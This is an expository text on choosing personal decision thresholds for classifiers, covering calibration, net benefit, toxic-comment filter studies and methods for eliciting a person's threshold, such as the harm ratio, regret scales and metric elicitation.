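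Setting the cut-off equal to t is right only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose Ana sets her cut-off at 10% on a version of the test that ranks people correctly but overstates their risk, so that someone with a true risk of 3% scores 10%. The software will flag everyone whose true risk is 3% or more. Say this is 450 people, of whom 98 are ill and 352 are well.

Ana wanted the setting that finds 90 cases with 200 false alarms. Instead, she gets 8 more cases and 152 more false alarms, or 19 false alarms for each extra case, when she was willing to accept nine. She would see no sign of the problem on the screen. Her net benefit falls from 0.068 to 0.059, slightly less than the 0.061 she would have had from the calibrated version with the cut-off at 30%, a setting meant for someone who weighs the errors very differently.

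Scores that are too low, like those of the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, cause the opposite problem. Assel and colleagues calculated the net benefit of four versions of one model at a prevalence of 20%. The versions ranked patients identically but gave them different probabilities.

| | t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Overstates risk | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
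| Understates risk | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Severely understates risk | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Act on everyone | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |

Overstating risk does little harm at a threshold of 5%, because people with such a low threshold want action in most cases anyway. Understating risk is more dangerous for them. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, both versions of the model that understate risk do worse than acting on everyone, so these users would be better off without them.

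Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives a simple way to detect failures this bad. Using a model is better than acting on no one only if the share of flagged people who are ill is above the threshold t, and better than acting on everyone only if the share of unflagged people who are ill is below t. A hospital can check both conditions with a set of past cases.

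But a model can pass both checks and still give users the wrong tradeoff. In Ana's case, 22% of the flagged people are ill and only 0.4% of the others are, so her 10% threshold lies well between the two. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues make the same point in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, and advise checking calibration even when a model is better than both simple policies. Accuracy matters most for people with scores near the cut-off, because a moderate error can move them across it. If users can choose any cut-off between 5% and 40%, the scores have to be accurate throughout that range.

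Ordinary training methods can cause large errors in predicted risk. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in patients with Kawasaki disease, an illness that inflames the blood vessels. Because aneurysms are rare, the developers artificially increased the share of cases in the training data. As a result, the model predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Shifting all the scores by a constant on the log-odds scale brought the predicted total into line with the observed one. The corrected model still overstated the risk of patients with high scores, so users would have had less reason to trust it at a high cut-off than at a low one.

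Recalibration barely changes how a model ranks patients, so it can't fix a poor ranking. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a line to the decision curve to show the highest net benefit that recalibration alone could achieve at each threshold. A developer who sees a large gap between that line and the model's own curve would have reason not to offer personal settings yet.

### What a slider marked "sensitivity" can mean

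Many controls don't show a probability. A slider may run from "low sensitivity" to "high sensitivity", with an uncalibrated score behind it. Moving it towards "high" lowers the cut-off, so the system will miss the same number of cases or fewer, and raise the same number of false alarms or more. A user can rely on this even if the score is uncalibrated.

The slider's position has no further meaning by itself. A setting of 90 out of 100 does not mean the system finds 90% of real cases, and the midpoint does not mean the two errors count equally. One step might add two false alarms in one part of the scale and two hundred in another. A user who knows she would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss has no way to find the matching position.

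A table of error counts would solve much of this problem, even if the scores were still uncalibrated. Ana could see that moving to the stricter position avoids only six false alarms for each extra miss, and keep her current position. Rousson and Zumbrunn give the general form of this rule, which uses the user's threshold and the prevalence of the disease to find the best point on the ROC curve.

But the table has to match the prevalence among the people who use it. In a group where only 10 people in 1,000 are ill, the same move would avoid 132 false alarms and miss only two more cases. That is 66 false alarms avoided for each additional miss, far more than the nine Ana would accept to prevent one, so she should now choose the stricter position, even though her values and the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

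## How much does a personal setting gain over a shared one?

Ana and Ruth would choose different cut-offs for the same test, so a shared setting will be wrong for at least one of them. If the clinic uses 30% for everyone, Ana's net benefit falls from 67.8 to 61.1 true positives per 1,000 people, a loss of 6.7. If it uses 10% for everyone, Ruth's falls from 35.7 to 4.3, a loss of 31.4, which is most of the test's benefit to her.

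The losses differ so much because of the 140 people who score between 10% and 30%, whose average risk is 14%. Ana would act on them as a group, but 14% is not far above her threshold, so she loses little when the clinic leaves them alone. For Ruth, 14% is less than half the risk that would justify an operation.

The gain from personal settings therefore depends on which shared setting they replace. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are like Ana and half are like Ruth. The table shows the test's value to each of them, in points of utility.

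| Setting | Ana | Ruth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 3.05 | 0.15 | 1.60 |
| 30% for everyone | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Personal | 3.05 | 1.25 | 2.15 |

Personal settings raise the average by about a third if the clinic had been using 10%, but by only 7.5% if it had been using 30%. A study that compares personal settings with a badly chosen shared one will make personalisation look better than it is.

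### How the loss grows with the gap

With calibrated scores, a user's best cut-off is their own threshold, and the definition of net benefit gives the cost of using a different one. (The derivation is this reference's own.)

Take a person with a score of s. If the scores are calibrated, acting on such people produces s true positives and 1 − s false positives per person, on average. A user with threshold t weights each false positive by t/(1 − t), so the net benefit of acting is

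s − (1 − s) × t/(1 − t) = (s − t)/(1 − t)

This is zero when s equals t, positive above it and negative below it. A cut-off of c instead of t changes the decision only for people who score between the two. If f(t) is the density of scores near t, there are about f(t) × |c − t| such people, and on average they are half the gap away from t. Multiplying these together gives the loss per person tested:

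loss ≈ f(t) × (c − t)² / (2(1 − t))

Doubling the gap quadruples the loss, because the gap is squared. Suppose 7 people in every 1,000 fall within each percentage point of the score, which is a density of 0.7. The table shows what someone with Ana's threshold of 10% would lose at different cut-offs.

| Cut-off used | Loss per 1,000 people, in true positives |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0.2 |
| 15% | 1.0 |
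| 20% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 15.6 |

Ana's actual loss at 30% was 6.7, not the 15.6 the formula gives. The formula assumes scores are spread evenly between t and c, but most of the people in the running example must score nearer 10% than 30%. The exact version is safer for a gap that wide. It multiplies the share of people in the gap by the distance between their average risk and t, then divides by 1 − t.

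Small mismatches between a shared setting and a user's preferred one do little harm because they affect only cases where the user was nearly indifferent. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, examined experiments that pay people for correct answers and found that fairly large shifts in a person's cut-off barely changed their expected winnings. They called this problem "flat maxima" and remarked that researchers had rediscovered it perhaps a dozen times, "with dismay".

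A wide gap between users' thresholds can also be harmless if few cases score inside it. A classifier that scored nearly everyone below 2% or above 90% would make almost the same decisions with a threshold of 5% as with one of 40%. Personal settings matter most when many scores fall in the middle and users want very different thresholds. If scores are evenly spread and the harms of a false positive and a false negative add up to the same total for every user, the best shared threshold is the average of the personal ones, and the gain from using personal thresholds instead is proportional to their variance. The loss from mismeasuring a person's threshold also grows with the square of the error, so a badly measured personal setting can do worse than a shared one.

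All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, and *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) shows that even slight miscalibration can lead to bad decisions. To put numbers on its example, suppose a classifier scores every case at 100% when the true risk is 98%. A user with a threshold of 99% will act on every case and get a net benefit of −1 per case, whereas acting on none would give zero. The loss is this large partly because this user counts one false positive as heavily as 99 true positives.

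### Evidence from medicine

Large gains are possible when people choose between quite different treatments. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, estimated that choosing treatments for 65-year-old Americans with prostate cancer according to each patient's preferences would be worth about $70 million a year, compared with $0.7 million for finding the treatment that was most cost-effective on average. But the gain almost disappeared when insurance shielded patients from the difference in cost between treatments. The $70 million is also a potential gain that assumes doctors learn each patient's preferences, and doctors who tailor their advice already achieve some of it. The study is about whole treatments, so it doesn't show what an adjustable cut-off would be worth.

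*Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (Vickers, Kattan and Sargent, 2007) comes closer to that question. It tests a model that predicts how much chemotherapy will help a patient after surgery for colorectal cancer, using data on 3,302 patients from seven trials. A patient's threshold is the smallest reduction in risk that would make chemotherapy worthwhile. Patients with intermediate thresholds benefited on average from using the model, which at best allowed 25% fewer treatments with no increase in deaths or recurrences. Patients with very low or very high thresholds did worse with the model than without it, and at worst the harm was equivalent to one extra death or recurrence per 143 patients.

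In simulations, the researchers traced this pattern to poor calibration at very high and very low risks, and to the serious consequences of errors for patients with very low thresholds. In theory, people whose preferences are furthest from the average have the most to gain from a personal setting, but they also depend on the part of the scale where scores may be least reliable.

### Personal cut-offs for toxic comments

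Jigsaw's Tune let readers set their own cut-off for toxic comments, but did not show whether this made the filter better for them. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, tried to find out. They recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected ratings of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The survey showed each participant 20 comments and asked how toxic each one was and whether the participant personally wanted to see it. Five people rated each comment. (These totals imply about 31 ratings per participant, so some people may have taken the survey more than once.)

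The researchers then looked for the cut-off on Perspective, the classifier behind Tune, that best matched what participants wanted to see. They did this for all the ratings together, for each demographic group, and for each individual.

| How the cut-off was set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0.37 |
| By race | 0.36 |
| By political views | 0.37 |
| By importance of religion | 0.41 |
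| By age | 0.44 |
| One for each person | 0.68 |

The paper describes the rise from 0.37 to 0.68 as an 86% improvement. Accuracy rose for 71.5% of participants, and the other 28.5% did no better with a cut-off fitted to them. Tuning by demographic group helped much less, and the largest gain was about 21%, from tuning by age.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also found that demographic profiles are a poor substitute for information about the individual. In *Beyond Demographics*, they trained a language model to predict how particular people would rate texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Telling the model who the rater was improved its predictions for new texts far more than telling it the rater's age, gender, race and education. For raters who were not in the training data, neither kind of information helped noticeably. To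 set a new user's filter, a platform would therefore need some ratings or choices from that user.

### How much of the 86% is real?

The baseline of 0.37 is worse than tossing a coin. Kumar and colleagues chose the cut-offs to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of hidden comments that the person wanted hidden) with recall (the share of unwanted comments that the filter hides). F1 does not count harmless comments that the filter correctly shows. When a classifier's score poorly predicts what people want, hiding nearly everything can produce the best F1.

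That seems to have happened here. The best shared cut-off could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.49, and about 91% of the comments scored above 0.18. At that cut-off, a precision of 0.35 means that the filter wrongly hid 59% of all comments. An accuracy of 0.37 means that it rightly showed another 5%. Participants were therefore happy to see about 64% of the comments they rated, so a filter that hid nothing would have had an accuracy of about 0.64. The same calculation for a cut-off of 0.49 gives an accuracy of 0.57 for hiding nothing. Personal cut-offs therefore improved accuracy by between 4 and 11 percentage points over no filter, compared with 31 points over the shared cut-off. Personal cut-offs chosen for accuracy might have done better, but a shared cut-off chosen for accuracy would have done better too.

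The researchers also fitted each personal cut-off and scored it on the same few ratings, which makes any method look more accurate than it is. If someone dislikes 10 of 20 comments for reasons unrelated to their toxicity scores, no cut-off can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new comments. But if an analyst tries every possible cut-off on those 20 ratings and keeps the most accurate, it will be right about 62% of the time on average, just by luck. A fair test would fit the cut-off on some of a person's ratings and score it on the rest. The shared and demographic cut-offs were fitted to thousands of ratings and so benefited much less from luck, which probably explains part of the gap between them and the personal ones.

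Some participants had little use for intermediate cut-offs. The researchers gave anyone who wanted to see every comment the highest possible cut-off, which effectively turned the filter off. At the other extreme, 21.6% of participants had a best cut-off of zero, which hides every comment. For many of them, this was probably because Perspective's scores did not separate the comments they disliked from the rest, rather than because they wanted everything hidden. If someone disliked 8 of 20 comments and the scores were unrelated to which 8, a filter that hid all 20 could get the best F1, even though it would be wrong about 12 of them.

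Kumar and colleagues deliberately picked comments that people disagreed about, which probably exaggerated the gain too. Half of the sample had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, where their pilot study had found little agreement, and only 15% scored below 0.3. In an ordinary feed, where most comments are harmless, fewer would fall between two readers' cut-offs. The researchers warn that overall accuracy on such a sample is misleading.

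The study is still good evidence that people want different things from a comment filter, since five raters gave identical ratings to only 15% of the comments. But its 86% figure is not a usable estimate of how much readers would gain from a dial like Tune's.

### One cut-off, one ranking

A more basic problem, which a better experiment would not remove, is that moving a cut-off changes only how many comments the filter hides. The filter always hides the highest-scoring comments first, so if two readers disagree about which comments are worse, no pair of cut-offs can satisfy both.

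In the study, Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a toxicity score of 0.83, although all five raters found it not at all toxic. It gave 0.48 to a message in capital letters that called a politician's party a bunch of clowns, which the raters considered quite toxic. A reader can't choose a setting that hides only the insult, because any cut-off low enough to catch it also hides the compliment.

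This matters less for Ana and Ruth, who agree on what it means to have the disease. They want the same ranking, from most to least likely to be ill, and differ only in where to set the cutoff. Readers of comments, however, may disagree about what the filter should detect.

Some researchers build the assumption of a single ranking into their models. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) presents a method that places every comment on one scale of hatefulness and gives each rater a severity. Raters answer questions about a comment, such as how insulting it is, on scales with several levels. The log-odds that a rater picks a given level over the one below it are

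θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ the difficulty of the question, α the rater's severity and τ the difficulty of reaching that level. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses the same model, explains that raters with a higher α have higher thresholds for calling something hateful. The model allows one rater to be more lenient than another across the board, but not more lenient about insults and stricter about threats. If people really were like this, a personal cut-off would be exactly the right tool.

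Some disagreements do look like differences in threshold. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses a dataset in which people labelled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The paper describes this as consistent with people having different thresholds for the same kind of harm. But it would also happen if one person thought racist posts were the worst and another thought sexist ones were. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to check whether the same people are consistently stricter across posts.

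The Kumar data may have too few raters per comment for this. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tried every way of grouping the raters of each comment and found that for many comments, no group of three or more was free of polarisation. They suspect that five raters are too few to represent all the relevant points of view. They also simulated a discussion in which men and women disagree about which of two comments is toxic. The ratings of each comment split clearly by gender, but the split disappears when the ratings of both comments are pooled. An overall measure of how strict each group is would therefore miss the disagreement.

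### Several thresholds instead of one

An obvious response is to give each user several thresholds. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that stores ten thresholds for each user, covering dimensions such as insult, humiliation, dehumanisation and violence, along with a weight for each dimension. A new user starts with typical values. When the user flags a comment, the system lowers the thresholds that the comment did not reach. It raises thresholds when the user lets a severe comment pass. Several copies of a language model, with roles such as linguist and psychologist, use the user's profile to assess each comment, and another copy makes the final decision.

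The researchers tested it on the judgments of 100 people from an existing hate speech dataset. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and neutral comments, so hiding every comment no longer earns a high score.

| Filter | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shared profile | 61.8% |
| Personal profile, one model | 74.5% |
| Personal profile, several models | 81.5% |

The gain is large, but the shared profile may again be a weak baseline. In a separate experiment, the personalised filters outperformed it after only two ratings from each user, when the users' profiles had hardly changed from the typical starting values. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better starting values, which everyone could share. The researchers also picked roughly equal numbers of very strict, strict, moderate, lenient and very lenient people, so the users probably differed more from each other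 than people in the general population do.

The test may also share a flaw with the 2021 study. The test used 1,702 ratings, or about 17 per person, and each of the 100 people had supplied between 10 and 25 in total. This suggests the researchers scored the profiles on the same ratings they had used to build them. They describe holding ratings back only for the experiment on learning speed.

The study also doesn't show that ten thresholds are better than one. The researchers didn't test giving each person just one cut-off, and they chose their 100 people for differences in overall severity, which one cut-off each could largely handle. They also report that BERTweet, a model with no personalisation, scored 80.5% on the same dataset in earlier work. That figure comes from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable, but it makes the 81.5% look less remarkable.

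The full system's errors were also lopsided. It caught 750 of the 752 comments that users considered hateful, but hid 311 of the 950 they considered acceptable, almost a third. Gajewska and colleagues argue that this is justified because seeing harmful content is usually worse than missing something harmless. Many users may agree, but although the system adapts to what each user finds harmful, its developers decide how cautious it should be. A personal cut-off would let users make that tradeoff themselves.

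Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, apply a similar idea to text that a language model writes. They gave each user a sensitivity profile with six categories, including insults, profanity and threats. To build it, they used Perspective to score the model responses that the user had rated in an existing dataset, then averaged the scores, giving more weight to responses the user disliked. They then compared seven ways of steering a model towards a user's profile without retraining it. All seven brought the toxicity scores of the model's answers 28% to 47% closer to those of the response the user had preferred.

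The researchers then tested whether these gains were personal. They removed the part of each change that all users shared and checked whether the rest matched the user's own profile better than a randomly chosen user's. The method with the 47% gain, which adds instructions and examples to the prompt, ranked among the worst on this test because it mostly made the text safer for everyone. Four other methods targeted each user's most sensitive categories, but their overall gains were smaller, at 29% to 35%.

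Even these profiles may not measure what people mind. If a user disliked every response equally, their profile would just average the toxicity of the responses the model had shown them, so someone who happened to see more insults would appear more sensitive to insults. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect exposure or the classifier's biases as much as real sensitivity, and they recommend checking the profiles with users.

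## How can a person's threshold be elicited?

Good personal settings require knowing each user's threshold. Users can state the number directly, or it can be calculated from their ratings or choices, or inferred from their behaviour without asking them anything. Ana, who would accept nine needless operations to avoid one missed case, can try most of these methods, and any that works should give a threshold probability of 10%.

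### Asking for the number

The simplest method is to ask Ana how high her risk of illness would have to be before she wanted the operation. Her answer is t, so no calculation is needed. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to narrow down t from both ends. At a risk of 1%, doctor and patient would presumably agree not to do a biopsy, and at 99% they would agree to do one. The doctor then considers 2% and 98%, and keeps moving inwards until the answer is no longer clear.

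Researchers use a more formal version called the threshold technique. *Different diseases, different needs* used it to study how much risk people with lysosomal storage disorders, a group of inherited diseases, would accept from gene therapy. The paper describes a choice between two treatments, one of which has a larger benefit and an added risk. The researcher changes that risk until the respondent switches. This finds the highest risk the respondent would accept from a treatment, which is not the same as t. To find Ana's t, the researcher would keep the operation the same and vary her risk of being ill.

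The harm-ratio question asks how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed case. If she answers N, then

t = 1 / (1 + N)

and her answer of nine gives 10%. A very similar question needs a different formula. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. That also gives a threshold of 10%, but the ten biopsies include the one that finds the cancer, so t is 1/N. Confusing the two questions makes little difference when the answer is ten, but an answer of two means 33% under the first formula and 50% under the second.

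Both questions take seconds to answer, but they rely on people being able to put a number on their preference and having the right disease and treatment in mind as they do so.

### Putting a value on each outcome

The standard gamble and the time trade-off measure the utility of each outcome separately. These utilities give the threshold t = H/(H + B), where H is the harm of acting needlessly and B is the benefit of acting when the person is ill.

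Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, describe the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in some state of health for certain and taking a treatment that brings either full health or immediate death. The interviewer varies the chance of full health until the person has no preference between the two options. That chance is the utility of the state, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In the time trade-off, the person says how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in the state. An answer of 7.5 years gives a utility of 0.75.

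Ana has to value three outcomes, since being well without an operation already has a value of 1. The table shows answers that match her utilities, with death valued at 0.

| Outcome | Chance of full health that makes the gamble equally good | Years in full health worth ten years in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Well, needless operation | 95% | 9.5 |
| Ill, has the operation | 75% | 7.5 |
| Ill, no operation | 30% | 3 |

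H is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and B is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, so t is again 10%. But the result depends heavily on the first row. If Ana had said 98% instead of 95%, her threshold would have dropped to 4.3%. A three-point error in the second row would have lowered it only to 9.4%.

The steps must therefore be small. Fusiak and colleagues changed the time trade-off by one year at a time, which suited their comparison of three treatments. With one-year steps, an interviewer would have to record Ana's 9.5 years as nine or ten, which would give her a threshold of 18% or zero.

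The gamble assumes that people weigh probabilities in proportion to their size, and the time trade-off assumes that every year of life counts equally. Both also require the person to think about death. That may be reasonable before cancer surgery, but it makes little sense to ask a reader what risk of death they would accept to avoid seeing an insult.

Fusiak and colleagues asked 123 people to try five methods on an imaginary treatment decision. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the gamble and the time trade-off at only 2.1 on average for being too complex, and at 3.1 and 3.0 for overall satisfaction. They liked PAPRIKA best, with a satisfaction score of 3.5. In PAPRIKA, people choose between pairs of treatments that differ in two respects. The other two methods seemed less complex but scored lower for satisfaction. However, more than half of the people who started the survey never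 finished it, and 59% of those who did had a university degree. Other patients might find the gamble considerably harder.

### Inferring the weights from choices

A discrete choice experiment shows people several pairs of hypothetical tests and asks them to choose one from each pair. The tests differ in attributes such as the number of false positives and false negatives. A statistical model then estimates how much each attribute makes a test more or less attractive:

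attractiveness = −a × false positives − b × false negatives

If each false positive lowers a test's attractiveness by a and each false negative lowers it by b, the harm ratio is b/a and the threshold t is a/(a + b). For example, if a is 0.02 and b is 0.18, the harm ratio is nine and t is 10%. The units of attractiveness cancel out, but both kinds of error must be counted over the same number of people.

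Adding other attributes can change what b means. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* describes an experiment that included false positives, false negatives, overdiagnosis and deaths from ovarian cancer. If deaths are a separate attribute in the model, b covers only the other harms of a missed case, such as false reassurance. A threshold calculated from a and b alone would then be too high, and the analyst would have to add back the deaths that missed cases cause.

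Percentages cause a different problem. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports the largest drop in specificity that people would accept for a 10-point gain in sensitivity when CT scans are used to screen for bowel cancer. The median was 85 points for patients and 25 for healthcare professionals. If 0.2% of the people screened have cancer, the gain in sensitivity finds two more cancers per 10,000 people, while an 85-point drop in specificity produces about 8,500 more false alarms. The patients' median therefore implies accepting 4,250 false alarms to find one more cancer, a threshold of about 0.02%. The professionals' median implies accepting 1,250, a threshold of 0.08%.

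If one person in ten had cancer, the same answer from patients would imply only about 77 false alarms per cancer, or a threshold of 1.3%. So the calculation is valid only if people kept in mind how rare the cancer was when they chose between percentages. At least a quarter of the patients would have accepted a drop of more than 85 points, so the experiment could not measure the largest drop they would accept.

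These experiments usually describe groups better than individuals, because one person makes too few choices for a precise estimate. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of choices. A clinic could ask a new patient a few questions to find her group, then use that group's threshold until it knew more about her.

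### A questionnaire borrowed from finance

Financial advisers often ask clients how strongly they agree with statements about risk, such as whether they would accept lower returns for a steadier investment. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a similar proposal for medicine from the ethicist Kathleen Creel and co-authors in philosophy and radiology. Before an examination, patients would fill in a short survey about false positives, false negatives, and too much or too little treatment. The doctor would then use the answers and the AI system's probability to choose a threshold for that patient.

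The proposal lets users override their stored profile on particular occasions. A patient who normally hates unnecessary procedures could say that this time she mainly wants to avoid a missed diagnosis. This is useful because a stored profile may not fit a new situation. Some patients will have no preference, so the system also needs a sensible default.

However, the proposal has no formula for turning the answers into t. One sample statement asks whether the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. Agreeing suggests only that she considers a missed cancer worse, which puts her threshold below 50%. Ana and Ruth would both agree, although their thresholds are 10% and 30%. To tell them apart, the survey would need statements with numbers. Alternatively, researchers could give a large group both the survey and the harm-ratio question,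 then fit a formula that predicts the harm ratio from the survey answers.

A threshold chosen without a formula can easily fail to match the patient's views. Stanford HAI's article suggests that a patient averse to treatment might have a threshold of 90% or higher. By the harm-ratio formula, a 90% threshold means that the patient considers one unnecessary procedure as bad as nine missed cancers. Many people who dislike surgery would surely reject that tradeoff if they saw it written out.

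### Two scales of regret

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, proposed a method that asks for two ratings. On a scale from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret they could feel), doctors rate how much they would regret failing to give a patient necessary treatment. They then use the same scale to rate their regret at giving unnecessary treatment. The researchers call these regret of omission and regret of commission. The threshold is

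t = 1 / (1 + regret of omission / regret of commission)

A doctor who answers 60 and 30 considers the omission twice as bad, so t = 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If Ana answered the same questions about her own operation, ratings of 90 and 10 would give her a threshold of 10%, and so would 45 and 5. Only the ratio matters, so it makes no difference whether a person uses the whole scale or only the bottom half.

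Tsalatsanis and colleagues also proved that this approach gives the same formula as net benefit. They define regret as the difference in utility between the actual outcome and the outcome of the right decision. A missed case therefore causes regret of B, a false alarm causes regret of H, and a correct decision causes none. Measured in units of one missed case, the regret from a false alarm is H/B, which equals t/(1 − t).

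In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 people are ill, so acting on no one causes 100 units of regret. With a cut-off of 10%, the test misses 10 people and raises 200 false alarms. For Ana, each false alarm is a ninth of a unit, so the total is 10 + 22.2 = 32.2. The test therefore saves her 67.8 units per 1,000 people, exactly her net benefit. In general,

regret avoided = ill people − false negatives − false positives × t/(1 − t)

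Subtracting the false negatives from the number of ill people gives the true positives, so dividing by the number of people tested gives the formula for net benefit. Someone can therefore answer in terms of regret and still use a decision curve. But the proof depends on how the researchers define regret, and it doesn't show that people's ratings measure H and B accurately.

The researchers illustrate the method with two imaginary doctors deciding whether to order a prostate biopsy. One answers 50 and 10, which gives a threshold of about 17%, and the other answers 70 and 60, which gives 46%. In their data, using a statistical model led to the least expected regret at thresholds from 8% to about 42%, so the first doctor should use the model and the second should biopsy no one.

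They then ask each doctor how much regret is acceptable. The doctors imagine 100 patients who each have a 20% risk of cancer. The doctor inclined to order biopsies would tolerate missing one of the 20 cancers, or 5%, and so would be comfortable skipping the biopsy for any patient whose risk is below 5%. The other doctor would tolerate 40 unnecessary biopsies among the 80 patients without cancer, or 50%, and so would be comfortable ordering one for any patient whose risk is above 50%. Each limit is some distance from the doctor's threshold, and a wrong decision about a patient whose risk is beyond the limit would not trouble the doctor much.

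Two ratings take little time, and Tsalatsanis and colleagues chose them partly because they consider the standard gamble and the time trade-off slow and mentally demanding. But the scale works poorly for low thresholds. Someone who answers only in multiples of ten can't get a threshold between zero and 9%. To express a threshold of 2%, which lies within the range that guidelines recommend for preventive tamoxifen, a person would need to answer something like 98 and 2. If the regret of commission is zero, the threshold is zero too, because the person would always want to act. (The paper gives 100% for this case, which appears to be a mistake.)

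### Comparing classifiers in pairs

People who struggle to rate errors may still know which of two classifiers they prefer. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians et al., 2018) turns this idea into a method called metric elicitation. The user sees the results of two classifiers, including their errors, and picks one.

Suppose Ana compares the test at its two cut-offs, 10% and 30%, and chooses 10%. Her choice shows that her threshold is below about 14%, where the two cut-offs would be equally good. Further comparisons can narrow the range.

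The method assumes that a user judges a classifier by adding up its true positives and true negatives, with a fixed weight for each. If the two weights sum to 1, the user's ideal cut-off equals the weight on true negatives. This is equivalent to t = H/(H + B), since H is how much better a true negative is than a false positive, and B is how much better a true positive is than a false negative.

The search starts with the full range of cut-offs, from 0 to 100%, and compares classifiers at five evenly spaced points, including both ends. When two cut-offs are on the same side of her threshold t, a consistent user prefers the one closer to t, so her choices show which half of the range to keep. The table shows Ana's search, assuming that scores are spread evenly around 10%.

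| Round | Range | Middle three cut-offs | Ana's favourite | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–100% | 25%, 50%, 75% | 25% | 0–50% |
| 2 | 0–50% | 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% | 12.5% | 0–25% |
| 3 | 0–25% | 6.3%, 12.5%, 18.8% | 12.5% | 6.3–18.8% |
| 4 | 6.3–18.8% | 9.4%, 12.5%, 15.6% | 9.4% | 6.3–12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3–12.5% | 7.8%, 9.4%, 10.9% | 9.4% | 7.8–10.9% |

The range is now about three percentage points wide, and its midpoint gives an estimate of 9.4%. Each round takes four comparisons, one for each pair of neighbouring points, so Ana makes 20 over five rounds. Four more would halve the range again. If her answers were perfectly consistent, seven well-chosen comparisons would have been enough.

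With seven people per 1,000 at each percentage point of the score, cut-offs of 9.4% and 10.9% differ in value to Ana by the equivalent of only about 0.02 true positives per 1,000 people. She would probably be guessing in comparisons this close, which come last, but a wrong guess would do almost no harm. A mistake in the first round is much worse, because if she misread the results and chose 50% over 25%, the search would discard everything below 25% and never return to it. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the method tolerates mistakes between options of nearly equal value to the user, but their proof does not cover someone who misreads a table.

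### Tests with real people

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to test it on people. Over video calls, ten participants aged 25 to 28 compared breast cancer classifiers, using flow charts and bar charts showing each classifier's results for 100 patients.

The search gave two people a threshold of about 3%, six a threshold of 13% or 14%, and the other two 33% and 36%. These thresholds correspond to harm ratios from 31 down to 1.8. The estimates at the low end are much less precise than they look. A final range three percentage points wide around 3% runs from 1.6% to 4.7%, so the person's harm ratio could be from 20 to 63. A search that divided the harm ratio into equal proportions would give more precise estimates for these users.

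Each participant then made 15 more comparisons between randomly chosen classifiers. The elicited weights predicted 91% of these choices on average, and 73% for the participant they fitted worst. The researchers had no baseline to compare these figures with. For some random pairs, anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm would choose the same classifier, so a single threshold of 13% for everyone might have predicted the choices nearly as well.

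In the interviews, all ten participants thought a missed cancer was the worse error, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to compare classifiers than to name a ratio. They also wanted to know how each error would affect the patient financially and emotionally. Without this information, each participant had to imagine the consequences, so some of the variation in their thresholds may reflect different assumptions rather than different values.

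Later work has mostly extended the mathematics. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) covers problems with more than two categories, fairness between groups, and users whose preferences don't follow fixed weights. It also raises the question of who should make the comparisons but doesn't answer it. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025), Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues added considerations such as money and delay, and tested their method on synthetic data.

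A more recent study with real participants examined policies for allocating donor hearts, not classifiers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare pairs of policies by six outcomes, including years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. Participants could also answer "too close to call". Finding a person's weights for the outcomes took about 40 comparisons on average, with a range from 17 to 74. The weights correctly predicted 76% of answers to ten further comparisons, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call".

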